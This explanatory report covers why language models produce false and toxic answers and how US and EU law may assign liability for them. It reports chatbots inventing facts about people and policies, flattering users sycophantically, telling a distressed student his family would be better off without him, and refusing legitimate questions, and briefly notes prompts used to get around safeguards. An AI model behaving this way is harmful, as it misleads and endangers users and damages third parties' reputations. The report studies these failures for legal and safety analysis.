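# Preventing false and toxic outputs from large language models: what companies and regulators do, and whether it meets the legal standard of care

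## False and toxic outputs, and who answers for them

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece from patterns in a very large body of human writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, and so do the summaries that now appear above many search results. Most of what the models produce is usable, but some of it is false, abusive or dangerous. Companies, regulators and courts are still working out who has to prevent such output and how hard they have to try.

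Two invented examples show the difference between false and toxic outputs. In the first, a homeowner asks the chatbot on a home-repairs website whether a local electrician, Jonas Weber, is reliable. The chatbot replies that the licensing board suspended Weber's licence in 2022 after a house fire, but neither the suspension nor the fire happened. This is a *hallucination*, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. In the second, a student tells a study-help chatbot that he has failed an exam for the second time. It replies that he is too stupid to bother with and that his family would be better off without him. This is a *toxic output*, meaning generated content that is hateful, harassing or threatening, or that encourages self-harm or violence. The two need different checks, because a filter for bad language would not catch the claim about Weber and the reply to the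 student contains almost nothing to fact-check.

### How a model produces text, and why it goes wrong

*Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model, in the technical sense, as a probability distribution over sequences of words. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. After "The capital of France is", nearly all the probability falls on "Paris". After "Jonas Weber received his licence in", the probability is spread over dozens of years that fit the sentence equally well, and the software still picks one.

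The probabilities come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the model and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. In post-training they adjust it further, partly by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. Then they build the model into a product with other parts, such as web search, content filters and hidden instructions that precede every conversation. GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is the product built around it.

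Nothing in pre-training marks a sentence as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that spelling mistakes still disappear as models grow, because spelling follows regular patterns. Birthdays don't, so a program that had to learn pets' birthdays from their photographs would keep making errors however advanced it was. In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

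Kalai and colleagues proved that a model fitted to the patterns of language will make some errors even if its training text contains none. Their proof does not depend on the model predicting one word at a time, so they accept neither bad training text nor next-word prediction as the full explanation for false outputs. A model can avoid a false answer by *abstention*, which means declining to answer when it is unsure. But most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for abstaining, so a model tuned for high scores will tend to guess. Human raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes, and post-training passes that preference on to the model.

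Readers can tell little from an answer's wording about whether it is a guess. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models whose weights anyone can download on 142 factual questions. The researchers asked each question twice, once in full and once with its subject removed, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The sensible response to the shortened version is to ask which chief. The models responded with a clarifying question or declined to answer about a third of the time. When they did answer, 52% of the answers were wrong, compared with 39% for the complete questions. Across both versions, three quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models hedged more often when they were wrong than when they were right, but the difference was too small for a reader to tell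 good answers from bad. The researchers had instructed the models to be concise and had set them to reason as little as possible, which may have suppressed some caveats. However, many commercial chatbots run under similar instructions, and the homeowner reading about Weber would probably have seen an unhedged statement.

The web text used in pre-training includes hate speech, threats and stereotypes, and a model that predicts human writing well will predict that writing too. Both *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) and *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) trace toxic output to this training data. The latter describes how such output can appear even after a harmless prompt, an effect researchers call toxic degeneration. Developers remove some of the material before training and use post-training to make toxic continuations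 unlikely, but they can hardly guarantee that none will occur.

The reply to the student may have another cause, which researchers call sycophancy. Models often mirror what the user has already expressed, so they may agree with a student who writes that he is worthless. Evidence on how much harm this does is still at an early stage. The *International AI Safety Report* cites research suggesting that chatbots can amplify delusional thinking in people who are already vulnerable, but finds no clear evidence that using them causes any particular mental health condition.

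### Kinds of false and toxic answer

The false answer about Weber could have come about in several ways, and the remedy is different for each.

If the model had no document about Weber, the suspension is invented. Training the model to abstain would help, and so would *grounding*, which means making a model base its answer on identified documents and cite them.

Now suppose the website had supplied the licensing board's page on Weber, and the answer reported a routine renewal recorded there as a suspension. This error is a misread source, and grounding did not prevent it. Comparing the finished answer with the page might have caught it. The misread text can be as short as the question itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and every answer was two or three instead of one.

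Researchers distinguish an answer's *factuality*, its agreement with the world, from its *faithfulness*, its agreement with the material the model was given. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) classifies hallucinations by this distinction. An answer can have one quality without the other, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. It may be true although the supplied document does not support it, or false because it repeats an error in that document. A company that checks answers only against its own documents will miss errors copied from them.

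An in-between case would arise if another Jonas Weber, in another town, really had lost his licence. Forrester (2026), in *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, describes this as entity conflation, in which each fact is correct about somebody but the answer is false about the person in question. Comparing the answer with its source would not expose the mistake unless the comparison also checked which Weber the source was about.

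The model might instead have answered that several customers have complained about Weber. If only three out of four hundred had, the answer would be true but leave an unfair impression, and it might not count as a hallucination. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call such output "careless speech", which includes small inaccuracies, oversimplifications and one-sided selections, delivered in a confident tone. They consider it more dangerous than obvious hallucinations because it convinces experts as well as lay people, and they propose a legal duty on providers to reduce it. Their case is more conceptual than empirical because, as they acknowledge, the harm is hard to quantify. Even so, a sentence-by-sentence fact check would not catch the remark about complaints, so any remedy has to address what an answer leaves out,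 for instance by drawing on a wider range of sources.

None of this would have helped the student. The reply to him is harmful whether or not anything in it is true. Developers train models to make such replies rare and add a *filter*, a separate program or model that checks prompts or answers and blocks some of them. Deciding what to block is difficult. The *International AI Safety Report* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all refused dangerous how-to questions about suicide and answered harmless factual ones, but differed on the questions in between. A filter strict enough to catch everything in that middle range will also block questions from a nurse or a worried parent. Blocking or refusing a legitimate request is called a *false refusal*, and it has its own drawbacks.

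Nobody can say how common each kind of error is overall. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies on accountability for language models and concluded that the studies on hallucination differ too much in definitions, prompts and subject areas for their results to be combined into one rate. The trend is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report* judged in February 2026 that hallucinations had generally become less likely over the preceding year, but that even leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates.

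### Who stands behind an answer

The repairs website is a *deployer*, an organisation that uses a model in its own service. It almost certainly did not build the model that produced the sentence about Weber. The *provider* is the company that develops the model or AI system and puts it on the market. The homeowner is the user. Weber, whose reputation was damaged, is a third party because he never used the chatbot.

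| Party | In the Weber example | What it can change | What is out of its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that built the model | Training text, training methods, built-in refusals, the decision to release | The documents and instructions that the website adds |
| Deployer | The repairs website | Instructions, supplied documents, extra filters, permitted topics, warnings, access to human staff | The training of the model and, often, the timing of its updates |
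| User | The homeowner | The question, and whether to check the answer before acting on it | Everything behind the screen |
| Third party | Jonas Weber | A complaint or a lawsuit, once he learns of the answer | Who asks about him and what the chatbot replies |

Real arrangements involve more parties. Chaturvedi and colleagues also list firms that retrain a model for a special field, application developers who write the prompts and connect the documents, and professionals who use the output in their work. None of them sees the whole system. The system also changes after release, as providers update weights and safety layers and deployers replace documents, so the version an inspector examines may not be the one running a week later.

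Legal labels also differ somewhat from everyday ones. Under the European Union's AI Act, "provider" includes anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then "puts the AI system into service under its own name or trademark". A repairs website that commissions a chatbot and puts its own brand on it could therefore be a provider of that system in law, even though another firm trained the model. Sadeddine and colleagues found this definition so broad that they split it in two for their analysis, separating the developer from whoever offers the product to the public.

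Deployers have sometimes been slow to accept responsibility for what their chatbots say. The *International AI Safety Report* lists a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers among the hallucinations it documents. Another company may own the model in such a case, but the business chose to use it to answer customers' questions about prices, and of the companies involved, only the business knew what its prices were. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), courts, regulators and insurers are now making businesses bear the cost of policies their chatbots invent.

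Users are responsible too, especially professionals. A lawyer who signs a filing answers for its content, whatever tool drafted it. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, the judge sanctioned lawyers who had filed a brief citing six court opinions that ChatGPT had made up. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the penalty was less for the first careless use than for continuing to vouch for the cases after the court had questioned them.

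That reasoning applies less clearly to an ordinary homeowner. A lawyer has a database of real cases to check against and a professional duty to use it, while most people have neither. Checking also takes work. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people corrected an AI system's mistakes less often when doing so took extra effort.

Third parties have the fewest ways to protect themselves and sometimes the most to lose. One of them, the conservative activist Robby Starbuck, is suing Google over false statements that he attributes to its AI. In July 2026 Google lost its bid to end the case early (*Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, Claims Journal, 2026). The suit can proceed, but the ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

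### The legal ideas involved

A *duty of care* is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm a given class of people. A driver owes one to other people on the road. It is much less obvious whether a model provider owes one to a stranger named in an answer.

*Negligence* is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The *standard of care* is the level of precaution that a reasonable person, or a reasonable professional, would have taken in the same position. The person suing must also have suffered harm. In an example from VCU Libraries' *20.3 Negligence Torts*, a worker whose paint bucket lands on a homeowner's car has to pay, but the homeowner would have had no claim if the bucket had landed on the worker's own car.

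Under *strict liability*, a defendant can be liable without having been careless. In US product law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, an injured person generally has to prove only that a commercial seller sold a defective product and that the defect caused the injury. One reason courts give for this rule is that a business can usually bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it injured.

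Defamation law protects reputation. According to the Digital Media Law Project, a claimant in the United States must show that a false statement of fact about them was published to others, was harmful to their reputation and was made with some degree of fault. Freedom Forum's *What Is Defamation?* sets out two standards of fault. A private person such as Weber must prove negligence, while a public figure must prove *actual malice*, meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

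Weber's claim would therefore depend heavily on what the provider and the website could have done before the homeowner typed the question. The same is true of a negligence claim by the student. Even under strict liability, whether the chatbot's design was defective tends to depend on whether a safer design was available. A precaution that barely lowers the error rate is poor evidence of care, and a company will struggle to justify omitting one that is cheap, effective and common among its competitors. Anyone who offers a chatbot to the public therefore needs to know which precautions exist, how well they work, and whether they would be legally sufficient.

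## Working out what level of care the law demands

In the United States, claims over a chatbot's answers mostly fall under the common law of torts, the rules on compensation that judges have built up case by case. Ramakrishnan points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that these rules apply to a new technology even before a legislature acts. The European Union has rewritten its product liability rules to include software, and the new rules apply to products marketed after 9 December 2026. A claim under the European rules depends on how safe the product was rather than on how carefully the company behaved, which is the test in an American negligence claim.

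### The four parts of a negligence claim

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. The claim fails if any one of them is missing.

People generally have a duty to take reasonable care not to physically injure others, but courts hesitate to extend that duty to published information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms needed liver transplants after eating a poisonous species it described as edible. A federal appeals court ruled that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. Middle Tennessee State University's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* quotes the court's worry that the threat of liability could inhibit people from sharing their thoughts and theories.

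Jane Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, thinks courts deciding who owes a duty should begin by presuming that AI output deserves the same treatment as search results or mass media, a view James summarises in *Negligent AI Speech*. A company that offers a general chatbot would then usually owe its users no duty to be accurate. In her introduction, which the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, she observes that people have always given each other bad advice on a very large scale.

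A presumption can be overcome, though. Doctors and lawyers owe their clients a duty when they give advice, partly because clients depend on that advice to fit their own situation. Wachter and colleagues note that a medical chatbot falls between a health website and a doctor because it draws on general sources but answers directly and personally. If it asks for a patient's symptoms and then recommends a dose, the comparison with a mushroom guide looks rather weak.

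Breach means falling below the standard of care, and most of the argument in a chatbot case is likely to be about that.

Causation has two parts. The claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened without the breach. If the student from the study-help example injures himself and argues that the provider should have used a better filter, he must show that the better filter would probably have caught the harmful reply. Neither side can settle this by asking the software the same question again, because its output depends partly on chance and may be harmless the second time.

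The breach must also be closely enough connected to the harm, which American lawyers call proximate cause. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023), in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, discuss a person who uses an elaborate prompt to get around a model's safeguards and then harasses people with the results. That person's conduct may break the link between the provider's breach and the harm, but a claimant could answer that the provider should have expected such prompts and prepared for them.

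The last requirement is damage of a kind that negligence law compensates. Bodily injury and property damage qualify, but lost money and distress often do not.

### Weighing a precaution against the risk

The best-known test for breach comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk with its cargo while its attendant was ashore, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have kept someone on board. Hand compared the burden of the precaution (B) with the probability of harm without it (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent if:

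B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so the risk was substantial, and an attendant during working hours would have cost little. The owner had to bear part of the loss.

Few precautions remove a risk completely, so it is more exact to compare the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. If a filter catches half of all harmful replies, its cost should be compared with only half of P × L. The test also applies to each further precaution separately, so a company with a good filter might still be negligent for omitting a cheap second check.

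For a chatbot, B includes engineering time, computing costs, slower answers and the legitimate questions a stricter system would refuse. P depends on the topic and who is asking. L could be a spoiled dinner, the loss of Weber's business or the student's life. The same company may therefore need only modest precautions for recipes but burdensome ones for conversations about self-harm. Courts judge the risk as a reasonable company would have seen it beforehand, so a provider whose own tests had revealed a problem could hardly call it unforeseeable.

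Judges and juries seldom multiply the likelihood of harm by its severity and compare the result with the burden of precautions. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, treats these as the main factors to consider together. Most AI cases probably allow no more precision than that, since nobody has good figures for how often a given error leads to a given injury.

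Hand also wrote the leading opinion on industry custom, *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugboats without working radio receivers missed weather broadcasts forecasting a storm and lost their barges in it. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand still held these owners liable, reasoning that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a useful device. Industry custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care but does not prove it. Medicine is the main exception, because courts largely let doctors set their own standard. AI developers are unlikely to get the same treatment, since Wachter and colleagues found no comparable professional standards for software engineers or data scientists.

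Henderson and colleagues would give custom more weight. They propose holding a company liable for a model's false statements only if it did not use standard practices for reducing them, and protecting companies that follow an agreed list of best practices from liability (a safe harbour). This would make the law more predictable. But if the whole industry's practices were inadequate, as the tug owners' were, the safe harbour would protect every company that followed them. The list would need frequent revision, preferably by someone other than the companies it protects.

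Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider a tougher rule. A developer that caused a catastrophe would face extra penalties if it had omitted a concrete safety measure that at least one comparable developer used, and if that omission was a plausible cause of the harm.

Some scholars would instead compare an AI system's performance with that of a reasonable person, or with other AI systems. Ramakrishnan doubts that this can work, because many tasks have no obvious human equivalent and there is no principled way to choose the comparison group of models. The group could consist of systems with the same architecture, computing power or job, and each choice might produce a different answer. Ordinary negligence avoids much of this difficulty because the court examines how people at the company designed, tested and released the system.

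### When the loss is money or distress

In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared an audit report for a client. A lender relied on the report and lost money, but New York's highest court would not let it recover damages for negligence. A defendant generally has no duty to protect others from purely financial loss unless there is a contract, an invitation to rely on the statement or some other special relationship. Courts fear that liability would otherwise have no clear limit, since thousands of people may act on one wrong statement.

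Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader's escaped parrot. If a stranger hears the parrot talk about the markets, buys shares and loses money, the trader owes the stranger nothing. But the same rule protects a developer whose model defrauds people, even if the developer carelessly failed to test for that behaviour.

Customers may have a better claim against a model's deployer than against its developer. An airline whose chatbot invents a discount deals directly with the passenger and invites the passenger to rely on the chatbot's answers. But Ramakrishnan finds that the model's developer currently has no duty, in tort or contract, to protect that passenger from the resulting loss.

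The rules on emotional harm are also narrow. American courts have allowed negligence claims for emotional distress from people who saw a close relative killed, people who were themselves in physical danger, and relatives of someone whose body a mortician mishandled. They have rarely allowed such claims from customers. In 2011 a New Jersey court held that a restaurant had no duty to protect vegetarians from the distress of having eaten its meat. The same limit would apply to the student if the reply left him distressed but physically unharmed. If he injured himself, the limit would largely cease to apply, and the dispute would be about duty, breach and causation.

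Ramakrishnan proposes two changes. The first is a duty to take care not to release a model that does something that would be fraud, outrageous infliction of emotional distress or another intentional wrong if a person did it. A general duty to avoid causing distress would go too far, because it might make a company liable for retiring a model that users had grown attached to.

Existing law gives some support for this. Leading developers have promised governments that they will guard against such behaviour, and Ramakrishnan argues that courts could hold them to those promises. New York's highest court has also let a fraud victim sue an investment bank for failing to supervise the employee responsible, even though the loss was purely financial (*Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, 2023). A developer makes the system that does the harm, so its connection to that system is closer than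 an employer's to a dishonest employee.

The proposal would help victims of toxic outputs more than victims of hallucinations, because telling a failing student that his family would be better off without him resembles an intentional wrong, while an invented date or price usually looks like an honest mistake.

The second change is a malfunction doctrine. Claimants normally need evidence of what the company did wrong, which in practice means expert witnesses. Under the proposed rule, proof that a model had encouraged someone to commit suicide would be enough to get the case to a jury, which could, but would not have to, find for the claimant without further evidence of carelessness. Courts already allow similar inferences when a product plainly malfunctions. Ramakrishnan thinks the rule is necessary because most of the relevant experts work for AI companies, used to work for them or depend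 on them for access to models.

A single terrible answer is weaker evidence of carelessness than an exploding bottle, because even a well-trained model will occasionally fail. The company should therefore be able to defend itself with records of its testing and safeguards. If the law allows that defense, the doctrine seems reasonable, because it puts the burden of explanation on the only party that has the records.

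Even with both changes, the prospect of lawsuits may discourage a company from investigating its own model's failures, because claimants can use the resulting evidence against it. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law is not enough on its own and that regulators must be able to require such investigations in advance.

### Fault in defamation law

The main harm to Weber is to his reputation, which American law protects mostly through defamation law. As a private person, he can win without proving actual malice. But under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) and later cases, a private claimant who proves only negligence in a matter of public concern can recover compensation for actual injury, but not punitive damages or damages that the court presumes without proof.

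A model has no knowledge or intentions, so a court has to look for fault among the people who built or deployed it. People at the company knew that the chatbot sometimes invents things, but not that it would mention Weber. If that general knowledge were enough for actual malice, every provider would always meet the test. Henderson and colleagues think courts will more likely require knowledge of the particular falsehood. A public figure would probably have to complain first and then show that the company let the false statement continue.

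Eugene Volokh, a specialist in free speech law, treats negligence in these cases largely as a question of design. He compares them to *design defect* claims, which allege that a product's design makes it less safe than the law requires. In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), he asks whether the company could reasonably have designed the program to make fewer defamatory errors. For example, the program could check whether a quotation appears in any source before attributing it to a real person. Volokh acknowledges that it is costly to have juries without technical training decide which designs were feasible, but juries already do this in cases about cars, medicines and surgery.

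The user's prompt also matters. If someone asks what crimes a named person has committed, a false answer is an assertion of fact. If someone asks for a short story in which that person robs a bank, the story is fiction, and Henderson and colleagues would not hold the AI company liable for it. A request for "factual support" for an accusation falls in between.

Henderson and colleagues also examine two other kinds of harmful output, help with crimes and speech that leads to someone's death, and expect liability to be rare. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), the publisher of a manual for contract killers could be liable for helping a murderer, but only after it had formally accepted that it intended to assist criminals. AI companies have no such intention. When speech contributes to a death, courts have usually required more than ordinary carelessness. Henderson and colleagues find it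 troubling that companies could so often escape liability because of their state of mind. For AI-generated defamation, they would drop the state-of-mind requirement and judge the system's design objectively.

*Inevitable Errors*, by Lidsky and Daves, takes a more lenient approach, arguing that defamation law should leave some "breathing space" for hallucinations, as it does for certain human errors. In return, companies would have to warn users how common hallucinations are and keep search records for a limited time. A company that did both would be treated as a distributor, such as a bookshop, which is generally liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. The records would help Weber considerably, because he has no other way of learning how many people saw the false answer. Warnings alone would do little for him, since he never saw them.

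### Free speech and Section 230

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through court-ordered damages. Volokh (2024), in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability*, considers AI output likely to be protected much as human writing is, with the usual exceptions, such as defamation. Salib (2024) disagrees, arguing that when ChatGPT produces a sentence, nobody with constitutional rights is communicating, because neither the company nor the user has thought of or endorsed the idea in it.

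In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech, as Bambauer reports in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*. The claimant's teenage son had died by suicide after becoming obsessed with a Character.AI chatbot. Whether the output is protected speech matters more in a case like that than in a defamation case like Weber's, because defamation is already an exception to the protection of speech.

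Liability may also discourage lawful and useful answers. Henderson and colleagues warn that developers might build systems that say only positive things about people, or nothing about them at all. Such a system could withhold true information about a sexual predator. The negligence test in principle accounts for this, because refused questions are part of the burden B, but people who are refused an answer almost never sue. A company therefore faces more legal risk from the answers it gives than from the ones it blocks. This is a good reason to prefer negligence to strict liability for false statements, and for courts to admit evidence of false refusals when deciding what was reasonable.

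A company may also try to avoid the question of care by invoking Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about Weber on a social network, Weber can sue the user but generally not the network. The protection does not cover content that the service helped create or develop.

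The law is unsettled on whether a chatbot's answer is its provider's own content. The James Madison Institute (2025), a think tank, argues that models remix other people's speech and would probably qualify for immunity. Henderson and colleagues think it depends on the design. A search tool that quotes a web page word for word has a fairly strong claim to immunity, while a model that composes new sentences has a much weaker one. The invented suspension of Weber's licence did not come from any web page, so it is hard to see who other than the company behind the model could have provided it.

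Drawing the line there could reward the wrong behaviour. A company might be immune if its model copied harmful text unchanged, but lose that protection if it trained the model to rewrite or soften such text. Congress passed Section 230 partly to stop services from being penalised for moderating content. Henderson and colleagues therefore want courts to ensure that good-faith efforts to remove falsehoods never increase a company's liability. Until higher courts or Congress settle the matter, providers would be unwise to rely on immunity instead of taking precautions.

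### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It imposes strict liability and now counts software as a product, whether the software runs on the user's device or over the internet. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) lists software as a service and AI systems among the products covered. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. A business that puts its own name on someone else's product counts as a manufacturer, so a website that brands a chatbot as its own could count as one.

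However, the preamble states that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view under the old rules in *Krone-Verlag* (2021). An Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a painful reaction. The court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could argue that a dangerous answer is likewise only information. The claimant would reply that the defect is in the software that generated it. The claimant's argument seems stronger because the preamble expressly names AI systems as products, but no court has yet applied the new text.

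A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including the product's instructions and warnings, its foreseeable uses, any ability to keep learning after release, and the needs of the people it is meant for. A homework chatbot for children therefore has to be safer than a drafting tool for lawyers. A product is not defective merely because a better one is released later. A manufacturer cannot exclude its liability in the terms of use.

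The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but the directive makes this easier in several ways:

- **Disclosure of evidence.** A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and must take account of trade secrets.
- **Presumption of defect.** The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
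- **Presumption of causation.** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it.
- **Technical complexity.** If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it.

The company can rebut each of these presumptions. The rule on obvious malfunctions closely resembles the doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American negligence law.

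A company also has a state-of-knowledge defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under the company's control. Member states may limit or exclude this defence in some circumstances. It will seldom help with hallucinations, because the industry has known about them for years and the defence does not cover a known problem that nobody has managed to fix. It might apply to a new kind of failure.

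The directive compensates individuals for death, bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of data they do not use for work. It does not cover purely financial loss or damage to reputation. It is more generous than American negligence law to someone like the student, but it offers nothing to Weber.

| Loss | US negligence law | EU product liability |
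|---|---|---|
| Death or bodily injury | Covered, if the court finds a duty | Covered |
| Medically recognised psychological harm without bodily injury | Only in narrow circumstances | Covered |
| Distress that is not a recognised illness | Only in narrow circumstances | Only if it results from covered damage and national law compensates it |
| Money lost by relying on an answer | Usually only with a contract or special relationship | Not covered |
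| Damaged reputation | Mostly left to defamation law | Not covered; left to national law |

The old rules still apply to products marketed before the deadline. However, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a substantial modification or update after the deadline can bring an older product under the new rules. Providers update their models so often that few chatbots are likely to stay under the old rules for long. Jones Day also explains that member states may not set stricter or looser rules than the directive unless it allows them to.

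Each country must write the directive into its own law by 9 December 2026. As of July 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Twelve others had prepared drafts: Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden. The German government adopted its draft in December 2025 and intended to copy the directive without additions. The *PLD implementation tracker* describes the new disclosure duties and presumptions as particularly challenging for German law.

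### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to fill some of the remaining gaps. It would still have required proof of fault but made claims easier to prove. If a company had broken a relevant legal duty, a court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of an effort to simplify EU law.

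In October 2026, members of the European Parliament disagreed over whether to bring such rules back, as Stanciuc reports in *EU lawmakers split over bringing back AI liability rules* (2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal a big mistake. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI companies to the makers of exploding phone chargers and asked for a liability act that would also cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook.

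Kokalari's answer does not deal with compensation. The AI Act lets authorities fine companies, but it gives someone in Weber's position no right to damages. The withdrawn directive might not have helped him much either. Wachter and colleagues analysed the proposal in 2024 and found that its disclosure rules covered only systems the AI Act classes as high-risk, and general-purpose chatbots are not high-risk by default. Its presumption of causation also applied only if the provider had breached an existing duty, and providers had no duty to make their models truthful.

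### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter and colleagues want to create that duty to reduce careless speech. They define careless speech as a response to a factual question that a reasonable user would take as true, but that contains errors, relies on a single school of thought, omits important context, shows no uncertainty, or cites sources that are missing or do not support it. A single answer like this misinforms one person, but the larger harm builds up over years as flawed answers spread into science, education, and the training data of later models.

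They found no general duty in EU law that would prevent this. Journalists, advertisers and scientists have duties of accuracy in some settings, but these do not easily extend to a company offering a general-purpose chatbot. The AI Act requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, but knowing this does not help people judge whether an answer is true. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is designed for services that host other people's content, and a chatbot generates its own. Liability rules require a specific injury to a specific person, which careless speech rarely causes.

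The closest precedent they found is a 2013 ruling by Germany's Federal Court of Justice. When people typed a businessman's name into Google, autocomplete suggested adding "fraud" and "Scientology". He had no connection with either and sued. Google argued in effect that the suggestions only reflected what other users had searched for. The court held that users expect suggestions to have some real connection with the name, and that Google was responsible for the suggestions because its own program had produced them. Google did not have to check every suggestion in advance, but once someone reported a violation, it had to prevent similar ones in future.

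The reasoning fits chatbots well, since they too produce text by statistical methods and users expect it to be true. But the ruling supports a much narrower duty than the one Wachter and colleagues propose. It protected an identifiable person's reputation, and only after a complaint. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a German court might not extend this protection to an answer that is merely incomplete or one-sided.

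The proposed duty would require providers to draw on a diverse and representative range of sources, report publicly on how they align their models with the truth, and involve the public in decisions about contentious topics. It would apply to both specialised and general-purpose models.

One objection is that courts or companies would end up deciding what is true. European judges have been wary of that role, and Wachter and colleagues cite the European Court of Human Rights, which declines to settle disputes about historical fact. They respond that no single body, public or private, should be the sole arbiter of truth. The duty would therefore govern how a company selects and checks its sources, without prescribing a correct answer to each question.

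This answers only part of the objection. A regulator can check, without deciding who is right, whether a company consulted several sources and disclosed its method. But it cannot judge whether those sources were representative without some view of which positions deserve inclusion, which is much of what people disagree about on a disputed question. The duty would be easiest to enforce where there is little dispute about the facts, such as whether a cited document exists and supports the sentence that cites it.

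## Identifying the regulations that apply

No government has enacted the duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, but several already regulate what chatbots produce. A company that breaks these rules may have to pay a fine or change its product, and the breach can also help a claimant in court. In the EU, it can lead a court to presume that the product was defective. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as proof of carelessness.

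### The AI Act's accuracy duty

The EU's AI Act bans a few practices, regulates "high-risk" uses in detail and leaves most other systems with few duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists scoring exams, sorting job applications, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the high-risk uses. A chatbot that answers questions about electricians is not on the list, and neither is a study-help chatbot, unless a school also uses it to mark exams or decide admissions.

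Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout their life. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must state that level and how they measured it in the instructions for use. They must also make the system as resilient as possible to errors, for instance with backup systems. The article gives no figures, but directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks. A provider that declares a 10% error rate for its exam-marking tool has met the duty to declare, but a regulator could still find the rate inappropriate. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's rules on robustness and cybersecurity.

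Article 15 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring and exams.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices.

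A system on the market by the relevant date stays exempt until its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

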